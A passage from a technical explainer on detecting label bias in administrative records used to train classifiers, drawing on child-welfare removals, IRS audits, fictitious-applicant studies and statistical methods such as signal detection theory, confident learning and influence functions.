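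Nationally, too, the gap was larger among children at risk (3.6 points) than among the rest (0.69). But the assumptions partly produce this difference, which weakens its support for the Michigan pattern. If removals were unrelated to risk, the gap would be 1.1 points in both groups. If every removed child were at risk, the gap would be about 6 points among children at risk and zero among the rest. Averaging over the range between these cases necessarily puts most of the disparity among children at risk.

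These findings seem to contradict the 2023 study by Drake and colleagues, which adjusted for local incomes and other factors and found that Black children had lower odds of entering foster care. The adjustment is justified if children in poor areas face more danger than later investigations reveal, but it hides a disparity that the national estimate includes if agencies in those areas remove children more readily at equal risk. Interpreting the two results therefore depends on which variables to control for, and the federal data cannot settle that question.

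The national disparity also fell from 1.9 points in 2008 to 0.76 in 2020, almost entirely because agencies removed fewer Black children. A classifier trained on a decade of removals would learn a larger disparity than the one in current practice.

### When the recorded race is wrong

All these comparisons rely on the race in the child's file, which in Michigan an investigator may have entered or changed. Baron and colleagues' follow-up on Michigan linked investigations from 2008 to 2017 to school records, in which families report the child's race. Investigators had recorded a different race for 8% to 9% of Black and white children.

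The agency's files rarely recorded a Black child as white or the reverse. Most children whose recorded race differed from the race their families gave were listed as multiracial or as another race, so an analyst who compares only "Black" and "white" entries drops them. According to a draft of the follow-up, the gap in removals among children at risk was 8.3 points when measured by the race families gave. Of this, 6.2 points came from children whose recorded race matched, and 2.0 points, or about 24%, were hidden among children whose recorded race differed. The margins of error are wide, and the 8.3-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 points.

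The Black children with a mismatched race were removed slightly less often than other Black children and were slightly less likely to face another investigation. This does not fit well with the idea that investigators changed children's race to disguise doubtful removals. Whatever the reason for the mismatches, an agency that uses its own race field to check its classifier for racial gaps can miss part of the disparity, even if it has a perfect measure of need.

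## Detecting label bias with an outside measure of need

Baron and colleagues could estimate the need of removed children because Michigan assigns officials by rotation, but their measure of need was another investigation by the same agency. Most agencies don't assign cases by chance, and a critic may distrust all of an agency's records. Researchers can instead compare the recorded labels, group by group, with a measure of need that the suspected decision-makers did not produce.

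If Z is the outside measure, the comparison is between groups in

P(Y = 1 | Z = z, A = a)

This is the definition of label bias with Z in place of true need, Y*, and it works well only if Z is close to Y*. Suppose 20% of group one and 10% of group two are in need, staff label everyone correctly, and Z is right for 90% of people in both groups. Among the people whom Z marks as in need, 69% of those in group one and 50% of those in group two are truly in need and so have a positive label. An auditor would conclude that staff were harsher to group one, although every label is correct. The risk of a wrong conclusion is greater if Z is less accurate for one group than for the other.

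### Injuries in hospital records

Hospital records are an obvious outside measure of need because hospitals don't decide which children a county removes. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) matched Allegheny County's maltreatment reports to visits at UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Most children in the county use that hospital, whatever their parents' income, so the data don't over-represent poor families the way Medicaid claims do.

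The researchers compared children whose scores would have triggered the high-risk protocol with all other reported children. The table gives the odds ratios for a hospital visit after the report. A ratio of 1 means that the odds were the same for both groups.

| Reason for the visit | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.23 | 1.60 |
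| Suicide or self-harm | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

If 5% of the lower-scoring children in each group later had an injury, these ratios would mean that about 7% of high-scoring Black children and 9% of high-scoring non-Black children did. Because the tool was trained on removals, the ratios are evidence that removals are related to physical danger, and that the relationship may be weaker for Black children.

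The table includes cancer as a placebo test. Dangerous homes don't cause cancer, so a score that measures danger should not predict it. The score's association with cancer was not statistically significant among all children together, but it was among non-Black children. Perhaps high-scoring non-Black families use this hospital more. As a crude correction, dividing each group's injury ratio by its cancer ratio gives 1.57 for Black children and 1.13 for non-Black children, which reverses the order of the two groups. The cancer estimates are too imprecise to establish the reversed order, but they make it hard to claim that the scores track injuries better in either group.

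Odds ratios also don't measure label bias, because they compare children only with others in their own group. Suppose 2% of low-scoring children and 4% of high-scoring children are injured in group one, compared with 4% and 8% in group two. The odds ratios are almost identical (2.0 and 2.1), yet high-scoring children in group one are injured half as often as those in group two. To find this difference, an auditor has to compare injury rates between groups at the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic illness.

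Even that comparison would suffer from selective labels, because parents can't injure a child who no longer lives with them. If the county removed high-scoring Black children more readily, those children would have fewer later injuries even if their scores were accurate. Vaithianathan and colleagues also ran some analyses using injuries from before the report, which partly avoids this problem.

### Are injury records fair, and do they measure neglect?

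A hospital record of abuse depends on a doctor's judgement, and doctors may share the caseworkers' bias. Stanford Medicine (2023) describes research in which Black children made up 18% of injured children but 33% of those whom hospitals suspected had been abused. For white children, the shares were 66% and 51%. Hospitals were therefore about 2.4 times as likely to suspect abuse when an injured child was Black as when the child was white. Black children remained over-represented after the researchers adjusted for type of insurance, a rough measure of income. MDedge's *Clinicians More Likely to Flag Black Kids’ Injuries as Abuse* reports a similar pattern in national hospital data from 2006 to 2016.

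The Black children under suspicion also had less severe injuries on average, which suggests that doctors suspected Black families on weaker evidence, although infra-marginality applies to this average too. If they did, an auditor who used abuse codes as the measure of need would overstate the danger to Black children and could miss a bias in the county's labels. Doctors must also report suspected abuse, so the same suspicion may lead to the hospital code, the hotline call and eventually the removal, in which case the code isn't really an outside measure.

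Counting all injuries avoids relying on the doctor's opinion about the cause, but it still depends on who goes to hospital. Suppose 14% of white children and 10% of Black children with the same score have a recorded injury. Black children's scores would seem too high. But if Black families went to hospital for only five of every seven injuries that white families would go for, the real rates would be equal.

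Most injuries are accidents. *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012) examined 260,294 hospital admissions in England of children under five with a fracture or an injury to the head or neck. The hospital codes linked only 3.2% of these admissions to maltreatment. A difference in total injuries between two groups could therefore come mostly from traffic or unsafe housing.

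The bigger problem for the Allegheny tool is that it mainly handles reports of neglect, and a child who is hungry or alone at night may never have an injury that needs treatment. *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse* found that 70% of the children it studied had no documented injury before a diagnosis of maltreatment. Other medical data are also of limited help. In *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity*, a model that used only insurance claims flagged 98.5% of maltreated children, but it also flagged about 90% of the others.

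Deaths are too rare to use instead, as the Allegheny developers also found. *Understanding the mechanism of racial bias in predictive risk models* (Dinh, 2021) examined a similar tool for newborns, using data on 52,520 children. At the rate Dinh gives, roughly 6 deaths per 1,000, there would be about 315 deaths, or an average of eight for each of the 20 scores in each of two racial groups.

### Tax returns checked at random

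Random checks remedy selective labels because staff don't choose whom to examine. The United States Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of taxpayers each year and examines their returns almost line by line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combined 71,878 of these random audits with 780,627 ordinary ones, in which the IRS had selected the taxpayer.

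The researchers focused on people who claim the earned income tax credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Software selects most of the claimants who are audited, and it doesn't use race. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their name and neighbourhood.

They then calculated the audit gap in two ways. In the first, a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black has a weight of 0.7 in the Black average and 0.3 in the non-Black average. This mixes the groups, so it tends to understate the gap. The second fits a line to audit rates as the probability of being Black rises from 0 to 1, which tends to overstate the gap. Voter records that list people's race supported treating the two results as lower and upper limits. Black claimants were between 2.9 and 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants.

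To find out whether this reflected differences in unpaid tax, the researchers needed the audit rate among people who owed the same amount. If D = 1 means an audit and K is the amount of tax that a person failed to report, Bayes' rule gives

P(D = 1 | K = k, A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = a) × P(K = k | D = 1, A = a) / P(K = k | A = a)

The first two quantities on the right can be estimated from ordinary audits, but the last requires random audits. For example, suppose the IRS audits 3% of Black claimants and 1% of others. Among audited Black claimants, 30% owe between $2,000 and $3,000, but random audits find that only 20% of all Black claimants do. The audit rate for Black claimants who owe that amount is then 3% × 30/20 = 4.5%. If the corresponding shares for other claimants are 24% and 12%, their rate is 1% × 24/12 = 2%. Unequal debts explain part of the original three-to-one ratio, but among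 claimants who owe this amount, the audit rate is still 2.25 times as high for Black claimants as for others.

In the real data, Black claimants had higher audit rates at every level of unreported tax. Elzayn and colleagues then used the random audits to simulate different ways of choosing the same number of people to audit. The table shows the resulting audit rates, estimated with the method that tends to understate the gap.

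| How the IRS chooses whom to audit | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest unreported tax, with perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest unreported tax, as predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, with perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, as predicted by a model | 2.84% | 1.09% |

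The choice of label reverses the direction of the gap. The main IRS program for these claimants targets overclaimed credits, which often result from claiming a child who doesn't meet the rules. Such errors were more common among Black claimants. But the largest sums came from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits are therefore a biased proxy if the agency cares about all unpaid tax, much as cost was a biased proxy for illness. If it cares only about improper credits, the label is the right one and part of the gap reflects real differences.

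But overclaimed credits explain only part of the gap. With perfect knowledge of them, the gap would be 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.96 in practice. The simulated model produced a gap of 1.75, so prediction errors probably account for much of the rest. These errors may come partly from birth certificates, which the IRS uses to check who a child's parents are. The father's details were missing more often for children whom Black taxpayers claimed.

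### What random checks can miss

Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that even the intensive random audits miss some unreported income, though mostly among the richest taxpayers. A flaw in the ordinary audits is more relevant here. The IRS conducts most of these by post and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer does not reply. Black taxpayers fail to reply more often, and some of those who do not reply were entitled to the credit. The audit file then records an overclaim that did not happen, which is label bias in the strict sense. This also affects the calculation above, because it changes the recorded debts of the people audited.

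Random audits can also correct the variable that defines the groups. When *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) grouped taxpayers by the income auditors found instead of the income on the return, average corrections rose much more steeply with income. Some people who look poor on their returns are richer people who hid their earnings. A benefits agency checking whether it treats its poorest claimants fairly could make the same mistake if it groups them by reported income.

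Benefits agencies could copy this method fairly easily, since wages and household members are matters of fact. In child protection, an agency could investigate a random sample of the calls that screeners turned away. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between need of 16% in one group and 12% in another, it would need about 1,200 investigations in each group, which would disturb well over 2,000 families whom staff had decided to leave alone. The investigators would also use their own judgement, so this would correct for the screeners' choices but not for any bias in the investigators' findings.

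### Reviewing files without knowing the family's race

If the suspected problem is biased judgement, an agency can have experienced reviewers reassess a random sample of closed files. It removes names, addresses and references to race, then asks the reviewers whether the evidence in each file supports a finding of neglect. Finally, it compares their findings with the original ones by the family's race.

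Child-welfare agencies in California have used a related practice, "blind removal" meetings, to decide cases with the family's identity hidden. Wormley (2023) analyses these meetings in *Racial Disproportionality in California's Child Welfare System*. Reviewers who test old labels must also not know what the original investigator decided, or they may just agree with it.

A case file can still reflect a family's race even when the reviewer isn't told it. A school's name or a past arrest can reveal it. The original investigator also chose what to write down, and may have described one mother as "overwhelmed" and another as "hostile" for the same behaviour. If investigators looked harder for faults in Black homes, the reviewers will read a longer list of faults and confirm the finding. Blind review is therefore more likely to miss bias than to find bias that isn't there, though reviewers can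 introduce errors by missing dangers that a visitor would have seen.

### Separating accuracy from the threshold

If the reviewers find that investigators made more mistakes about one group, the investigators may have demanded less evidence before recording neglect in that group, or they may have found its cases harder to judge. These two causes call for different remedies. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgement, can distinguish between them.

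Bakalar and colleagues proposed a model for reviewers who decide whether posts on a social network are bullying, with an expert's decision as the correct answer. Each case gives the decision-maker an amount of evidence, called the signal. Signals from truly negative cases follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Signals from truly positive cases have the same spread but a higher mean, d′. The decision-maker records a positive whenever the signal is above a threshold, t.

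If FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the share of truly positive cases missed, then

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the point below which a share q of the standard normal distribution lies. A high d′ means that the decision-maker can tell the two kinds of case apart.

The threshold t is on an arbitrary scale, but it can be converted into a probability. If a share φ of the group is truly positive, the chance that a borderline case is positive is

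1 / (1 + ((1 − φ)/φ) × exp(d′²/2 − t × d′))

Bakalar and colleagues call this the *implied threshold*. It should be the same for every group if mistakes are equally harmful in each.

In the invented example below, blind reviewers examine 1,000 files from each of three groups and find neglect in 200 files from each.

| | Group one | Group two | Group three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect that investigators had recorded (of 200) | 140 | 166 | 102 |
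| Neglect recorded wrongly (of 800) | 80 | 160 | 96 |
| Threshold, t | 1.28 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| Accuracy, d′ | 1.81 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| Implied threshold | 33% | 18% | 33% |

Investigators wrongly recorded neglect more often in groups two and three than in group one. In group two they recognised neglect as well as in group one but recorded it on much weaker evidence, when the chance of neglect was only 18%. They acted as though missing a case was 4.4 times as bad as a wrong finding, compared with twice as bad in group one. In group three they used the same standard as in group one but were worse at recognising neglect. Clearer rules about the standard of proof might help group two, while investigators need better information about group three, for example through more interpreters.

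Bias can also lower accuracy. Bakalar and colleagues note that someone who cares less about a group may rush its cases, which produces mistakes in both directions and lowers d′ without changing the threshold. The model also assumes a single bell-shaped distribution for each kind of case. Its estimates are wrong if the files are a mixture of obvious neglect, obvious safety and a separate cluster of ambiguous cases, which fairly describes many hotlines' work.

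Mumpower and McClelland (2014), in *A signal detection theory analysis of racial and ethnic disproportionality*, applied signal detection theory to counts of reports and substantiated findings in national and state child-welfare data. Because these counts do not include a reviewer's verdict on each case, any calculation from them needs an estimate of true maltreatment in each racial group. The available estimates are too imprecise to give much confidence about which thresholds staff apply.

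### Fictitious applicants

Every method so far has to measure need after the event. In an audit study, researchers create the cases and make need equal from the start. They send matched fictitious applications to real employers or agencies, vary only a characteristic such as race or age, and count the replies. Any gap in replies larger than chance would produce is unequal treatment.

*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) used an existing study of this kind to test classifiers. The study's designers had sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of younger applicants and 14% of middle-aged and older ones, whom Sariola and colleagues treated as one older group.

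Equal treatment would give both groups the same callback rate. Based on the published totals, about 408 callbacks would have to move from younger to older applicants, which would change roughly 2% of all the labels. The audit study establishes this total but doesn't identify which labels are wrong. To choose them, the researchers trained a model to predict callbacks and switched each applicant's age in the model's input. They changed the labels for which age seemed to have mattered most, until the two rates were equal.

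They then tested a common remedy, which deletes rejected older applicants from the training data until both groups have the same callback rate but leaves the remaining labels unchanged. The table shows the gap in false positive rates, in percentage points, for one type of classifier (a random forest). A positive label is good for the applicant here, so a positive gap means that the classifier favours undeserving younger applicants over undeserving older ones.

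| Training data | Labels used for the test | Original data | Data with twice the discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected older applicants deleted | Employers' decisions | −3.1 | −3.8 |
| Rejected older applicants deleted | Repaired | +4.2 | +13.3 |
| Repaired labels | Repaired | +1.7 | +4.9 |

The remedy seems to have overcorrected slightly when the classifier is tested against the employers' own decisions, but the same classifier still favours younger people when tested against the repaired labels. With a neural network, the gap on the repaired labels was 9.5 points.

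An example from the paper shows how biased labels can understate a gap in false positive rates. Suppose a classifier selects 30 of 100 younger applicants whom employers rejected, and 20 of 100 older ones. The measured gap is 10 points. Now suppose 20 other younger applicants got a callback only because of their age, and the classifier selected 15 of them. Those 15 are really false positives, so the younger group's rate is 45 out of 120, or 37.5%. Suppose also that employers rejected 20 of the 100 older applicants because of their age, and the classifier selected 15 of those. Those 15 selections were correct, which leaves 5 false positives out of 80, or 6.25%. The true gap is about 31 points.

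The finding is a good reason to distrust fairness tests that use suspect labels, but the exact figures are less certain. The repaired labels come from the researchers' own model, so they are partly a guess about which applicants suffered discrimination. A classifier trained on repaired labels also has an advantage when the test labels were repaired the same way, so the improvement from 4.2 to 1.7 points may be overstated. And the classifiers were only slightly better than chance at predicting callbacks, which is unsurprising because the researchers had made the résumés so similar.

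Audit studies can test only the part of a decision that is based on what the applicant sends. They could test whether a housing office or a childcare programme answers enquiries equally, but a fictitious family can't receive a home visit. Fictitious calls to a child-abuse hotline would take investigators away from real children. A safer method is to show staff a *vignette*, a written case in which researchers vary the family's race at random. However, staff know that no child is affected, and they may judge the case more carefully than they would a real one at the end of a long shift.

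### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they cost and in which labels they can test.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Labels it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or other outside records | Linked records from a service that most families use | Legal agreements and data matching, but little per case | Removals or findings that involve physical abuse |
| Random checks | Authority to examine people whom nobody suspects | Staff time and intrusion; a US tax audit of a credit claimant costs about $23, or $370 with substantial business income | Benefit fraud, overpayments and eligibility |
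| Blind review of files | Detailed case files and reviewers from outside the original team | Staff time to edit and read each file | Screening decisions and findings of neglect |
| Fictitious applicants or vignettes | A decision that staff make from written information | Low cost per case, but some deception or an artificial setting | Access to services, and screening decisions if researchers use vignettes |

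A benefits agency should probably choose random checks, because they measure what it cares about and can be cheap. Child protection has no equally good option for neglect. Blind review is the most practical one, and because it tends to hide bias, any gap it does find should be taken seriously. Finding no gap is much less reassuring, since the reviewers see only what the original investigator wrote. Vignettes can help because the researcher writes the file and every reviewer reads the same facts about the family.

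## Detecting label bias from the records alone

Many agencies have no random checks, no rotation of cases and no hospital data to match against their files. An analyst can still learn a good deal from the files alone, but no statistical method can recover the rate of true need from them without an assumption about the mistakes staff make.

### Why the records are not enough

Let p be the share of a group that is truly in need, s the share of those people whom staff record as in need, and f the share of everyone else whom staff wrongly record. The recorded rate is then

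P(Y = 1) = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the files list 12.5% of the families in a group as in need. If staff list 80% of the families who are in need and 5% of the others, true need is 10%, because 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.125. If they list 50% and 2%, true need is about 21.9%, because 0.5 × 0.219 + 0.02 × 0.781 is also about 0.125. Both explanations fit the files, so collecting more files would not distinguish them.

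In the earlier example of the 2,000 families, the recorded rates were 6.8% in group one and 12.5% in group two, although need was 10% in both. The files would look the same if need in group two were 21.9% and staff had recorded 50% of families in need and 2% of the others in both groups, so either label bias or a real difference in need could explain the whole gap.

More detailed files don't solve the problem. The equation holds separately for every kind of family, such as single parents with a toddler, but each kind has its own p, s and f, so every new equation adds three new unknowns.

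### Ruling out chance

An analyst should first check whether the gap could be due to chance. With the standard error formula used earlier for the home-visiting trial, the 5.7-point gap between the two groups has a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 8.3 points.

A permutation test also checks whether the gap could be due to chance, but without assuming that the gap follows a normal distribution. The analyst leaves the recorded labels in place, shuffles group membership among the files and recalculates the gap, then repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

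For a very small sample, the analyst can count every possible shuffle. Suppose investigators substantiate neglect in four of five families in group one and one of five in group two, a gap of 60 percentage points. Five positive findings can be distributed among ten families in 252 ways, and 52 of them give a gap of 60 points or more in either direction. The p-value is 0.21, so even a gap this large is weak evidence. Among the 2,000 families, by contrast, only about two shuffles in 100,000 would produce a gap of 5.7 points or more.

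When shuffling, the analyst should keep siblings on the same report together, because they often share a finding. Otherwise the test treats three siblings as three independent pieces of evidence and makes the gap look more significant than it is. If some offices are stricter than others and serve different populations, the analyst can shuffle only within each office to see whether a gap remains among families that the same office handled.

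A small p-value shows only that the recorded rates really differ. Both explanations of the 12.5% are still possible.

### Separating the model's errors from the labels

To find out how much of the gap in a classifier's output was already in its labels, the analyst next compares three gaps, using files left out of the training data. The figures below are invented.

| | Group one | Group two | Gap in percentage points |
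|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as in need | 6.8% | 12.5% | 5.7 |
| Average predicted risk | 6.8% | 14.5% | 7.7 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 4% | 18% | 14 |

The model overestimates group two's risk even compared with its own labels, which adds 2 points to the gap. Turning the risks into flags adds another 6.3 points. The agency should fix both problems before changing labels, since perfect labels would not remove either. In a real case of this kind, the German unemployment model greatly widened a small gap in its labels.

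If the first two rows match, the model is reproducing the records faithfully on average, including any label bias in them.

Comparing the model's accuracy between groups is riskier, because the analyst has to measure accuracy against the suspect labels. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained models to mark which pixels of an image belong to an object, using face images in which they had deliberately shrunk the outlines on some of the women's pictures. When they raised the share of altered pictures from 50% to 75%, the accuracy gap between men and women seemed to fall from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, but measured against the original outlines, it rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

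### Outcome tests on marginal cases

An outcome test compares how often decisions about each group turn out to be justified. Averages over all cases can mislead because they include cases that were not close calls, a problem called infra-marginality. The analyst therefore needs the cases that staff only just decided to act on. If a hotline assigns calls by rotation, the analyst can find these cases by comparing two screeners who refer different shares of calls for investigation. In the invented example below, one refers 400 of every 1,000 calls and the other refers 500.

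| Per 1,000 calls about each group | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| Families in need among the 400 calls referred | 160 | 190 |
| Families in need among the 500 calls referred | 190 | 200 |
| Average hit rate for the 500 calls | 38% | 40% |
| Hit rate for the extra 100 calls | 30% | 10% |

The extra 100 calls lead to 30 families in need in group one and only 10 in group two, so the screener who refers more calls refers borderline calls about group two on much weaker grounds. The average hit rates obscure this difference because they suggest that this screener has much the same standard for both groups. If the agency uses the screening decision as its training label, the difference is direct evidence of label bias.

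The test assumes that the screener who refers more calls would have referred every call the other screener referred. It also assumes that investigators' findings are correct. If investigators wrongly found need in 20 of the other 90 families in group two's extra calls, the hit rate would be 30% in both groups and the test would detect no bias. An outcome test can check screening decisions against the findings but not whether the findings are right. Removals are even harder to test because of selective labels.

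### Labels that disagree with similar cases

Other methods look for individual labels that seem wrong given how staff recorded similar cases. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) lists the steps of one such method, *confident learning*, as estimation, pruning and retraining.

The analyst trains a model on some of the files and uses it to predict the labels of the rest, repeating with different splits until every file has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. Suppose the files recorded as neglect have an average predicted probability of neglect of 60%. The analyst uses that average as the threshold for neglect, so a file recorded as "no neglect" with a 75% predicted probability of neglect counts as a probable missed case. The analyst uses a similar threshold for "no neglect" to identify probable false findings of neglect. From these counts, the analyst estimates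 how many labels of each kind are wrong, removes that many of the least plausible ones, and trains the model again.

Standard confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true answer. In child protection, this would mean that investigators are equally likely to make a false finding of neglect whatever the family's group. Label bias violates this assumption. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) proposed a version for label bias that treats the groups separately. This version identified biased labels in hate-speech data and outperformed competing methods.

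*Influence functions* start from the model's mistakes and trace them back to the training data. They estimate how the model's error on one test case, k, would change if one training case, j, counted for slightly more:

influence of j on k = −∇L(k)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(j)

Here L is the model's error on a case, and ∇L describes how that error changes as the model's parameters change. H is a matrix that measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters. A positive result means that giving case j more weight would worsen the prediction for case k, so a wrongly labelled case should tend to have a high score.

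Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, tested this on images of handwritten fours and nines. They relabelled a random 20% of the nines as fours, trained a model and calculated each training image's average influence on the test images it misclassified. At one threshold, the scores picked out almost 90% of the altered labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. The method was much less successful on chest X-rays, where the researchers had changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. The altered X-rays tended to score higher, but so did many correctly labelled ones. The researchers suggest this was partly because they calculated H for only the last layer of a large network.

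Case files are probably more like the X-rays than the digits, since two competent people can disagree about whether a child was neglected but rarely about whether a digit is a nine. The test images also had their original labels, while an agency's test labels come from the same staff as its training labels.

### Why these methods miss consistent bias

All these methods flag unusual labels, which works for scattered errors but fails when staff apply a bias consistently.

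Suppose 100 files describe families in group two who left a nine-year-old alone for an evening, and none of the children was neglected. If investigators recorded neglect in 15 of the files, a model that recognises this kind of case will predict a 15% chance of neglect, and the 15 wrong labels will stand out because they disagree with the prediction. If investigators recorded neglect in 90 of the files, the model will predict 90%, and the ten correct labels will stand out instead. An analyst who changes those ten to match the rest will leave all 100 files wrongly labelled as neglect.

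Hiding the group from the model sometimes helps. Suppose there are also 900 such files about group one, in which investigators recorded neglect 10% of the time. A model that can't tell the groups apart will predict an 18% chance of neglect for all 1,000 files, because 180 of them have positive entries. Every positive entry will then look suspicious, so the analyst will flag 90% of group two's files and 10% of group one's. This difference is a useful warning, but it would also appear if group two's children really had been in danger for reasons that the features don't capture. It disappears if other features reveal the group.

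Parikh and colleagues saw the signal weaken in this way when they applied confident learning to their face images. With unaltered outlines, the method flagged possible errors in about 3% of the marked area for both men and women. When they shrank the outlines on half of the women's images, the figure rose to 15.0% for women and hardly changed for men. But when they altered the outlines on all the women's images, the gap narrowed because the model had learned the altered outlines as normal.

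The method can also raise false alarms. In photographs of skin lesions, it flagged possible errors in 27.2% of the marked area for people with darker skin and 13.9% for people with lighter skin, before the researchers had altered anything. They acknowledge that some lesions may simply be harder to outline.

A small number of trustworthy labels can help detect bias in the rest. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) examined people's ratings of language model answers, where raters may favour an answer because it is long or flattering. Influence functions detected these biases accurately with as few as 50 expert-checked examples. An agency could have 50 of its files checked through blind review, but it would then rely on an outside measure of need as well as its own records.

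### The Data Bias Profile

Instead of looking for individual errors, Ceccon and colleagues propose a *Data Bias Profile*, which summarises a whole dataset with three numbers:

- *Representation difference* is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share.
- *Proxy strength* is the measure, used in their earlier experiments, of how well the other features reveal a person's group.
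- *Separation difference* is meant to detect label bias.

Separation difference depends on how well a model ranks people who have a positive label above people who have a negative one. A positive label is good for the person here. The measure averages two gaps:

1. The chance that the model ranks a positive from the advantaged group above a negative from the disadvantaged group, minus the chance that it ranks a positive from the disadvantaged group above a negative from the advantaged group.
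2. The chance that the model ranks a positive above a negative within the advantaged group, minus the same chance within the disadvantaged group.

If the chances are 90% and 70% for the first gap and 80% and 74% for the second, the separation difference is (0.20 + 0.06)/2 = 0.13. Label bias should increase this difference because some of the disadvantaged group's members who are labeled negative are really positive. They look like positives, so the model has trouble separating them from those labeled positive, and it also learns to give the whole group lower scores.

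Ceccon and colleagues tested the profile by adding each kind of bias to their datasets in turn. Separation difference rose when they flipped labels and stayed fairly flat when they removed members of the disadvantaged group or added features that revealed group membership. But flipping labels barely changed the measure in the COMPAS reoffending data, which is worrying because those data are the closest in the study to an agency's case files.

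The profile has no thresholds for deciding how much bias is too much, so it is useful only for comparing datasets. The researchers also concede that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data in which the groups really differ. As an extreme example, suppose every label is correct, 30% of the advantaged group and 10% of the disadvantaged group are positive, and the features contain no information except a person's group. The model will rank everyone in the advantaged group above everyone in the disadvantaged group. The first gap is then 1 and the second is 0, so correct labels produce a separation difference of 0.5.

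Something similar may have happened in one of the study's own examples. The profile indicates considerable label bias against unmarried people in American census data, where the label is an income above $50,000. About 45% of married people and 7% of unmarried people had incomes that high. Much of that gap is probably real, since many unmarried people are young and just starting their careers.

### The desert decision

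To estimate true need, an analyst has to make assumptions about how staff err. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) give one sufficient set of assumptions in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*. They define the *desert decision* as the decision a person deserves, given their actions, efforts or abilities. Nobody observes it, so it has the same role as true need, Y*.

Suppose an agency awards hardship grants, and an analyst divides otherwise similar applicants by group and by whether they recently lost a job. The records give four approval rates. Behind them are 12 unknown numbers, because each of the four sets of applicants has its own share of deserving people, its own rate of wrongful refusals and its own rate of wrongful approvals. Zhang and colleagues reduce the 12 unknowns to four with three assumptions:

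- *Equal desert.* Applicants with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to deserve a grant in both groups.
- *One-sided errors.* Staff may refuse deserving people in the disadvantaged group or approve undeserving people in the advantaged group, but they never do the reverse.
- *An auxiliary variable.* Some characteristic, here job loss, changes how likely people are to deserve a grant but not how likely staff are to treat them unfairly.

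Let τ be the share of applicants who deserve a grant, α the share of deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group whom staff refuse, and β the share of undeserving applicants in the advantaged group whom staff approve. Then

approval rate in the disadvantaged group = τ × (1 − α)

approval rate in the advantaged group = τ + (1 − τ) × β

τ takes one value for people who lost a job and another for people who did not, while α and β stay the same. Suppose the records show these approval rates:

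| | No job loss | Job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group | 12% | 30% |
| Advantaged group | 28% | 55% |

Discrimination lowers both of the disadvantaged group's approval rates by the same proportion, so people who lost a job must be 30/12 = 2.5 times as likely to deserve a grant as people who did not. Favouritism likewise lowers the advantaged group's refusal rates, 72% and 45%, by the same proportion, so people who did not lose a job must be 72/45 = 1.6 times as likely to be undeserving as people who did. Both conditions hold only if 20% of applicants without a job loss and 50% of those with one deserve a grant. Staff therefore refuse 40% of deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group and approve 10% of undeserving applicants in the advantaged group.

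The calculation is ingenious, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the groups are equally deserving. The same four approval rates would appear if staff made no mistakes and the groups differed in how many people deserved a grant. An analyst using the method would still conclude that staff refused 40% of deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group. Zhang and colleagues allow the analyst to enter a real difference between the groups and recalculate, but the analyst has to get the size of that difference from another source. In child protection, the dispute is about whether the groups have equal need.

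The results can also be wrong if errors go in both directions. Suppose staff in the example also approve 5% of undeserving applicants in the disadvantaged group. The method would then estimate that 27% of applicants without a job loss deserve a grant, instead of 20%, and that favouritism towards the advantaged group is about 2%, instead of 10%. In simulations with 4,000 cases, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true amount of unfairness 96% of the time when the assumptions held, but only 84% of the time when staff made errors in the direction assumed to be impossible 10% of the time. With 2,000 cases, coverage fell only to 85%, probably because having fewer cases leaves a wider interval around the wrong answer.

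The auxiliary variable is also hard to find. Job loss is not a valid choice if staff are more suspicious of job loss claims from applicants in the disadvantaged group.

The records can sometimes show that the assumptions are false, for example if the disadvantaged group has the higher approval rate among people who lost a job. But passing such checks does not show that the assumptions are true, because the example passes all of them whether or not its groups differ in need.

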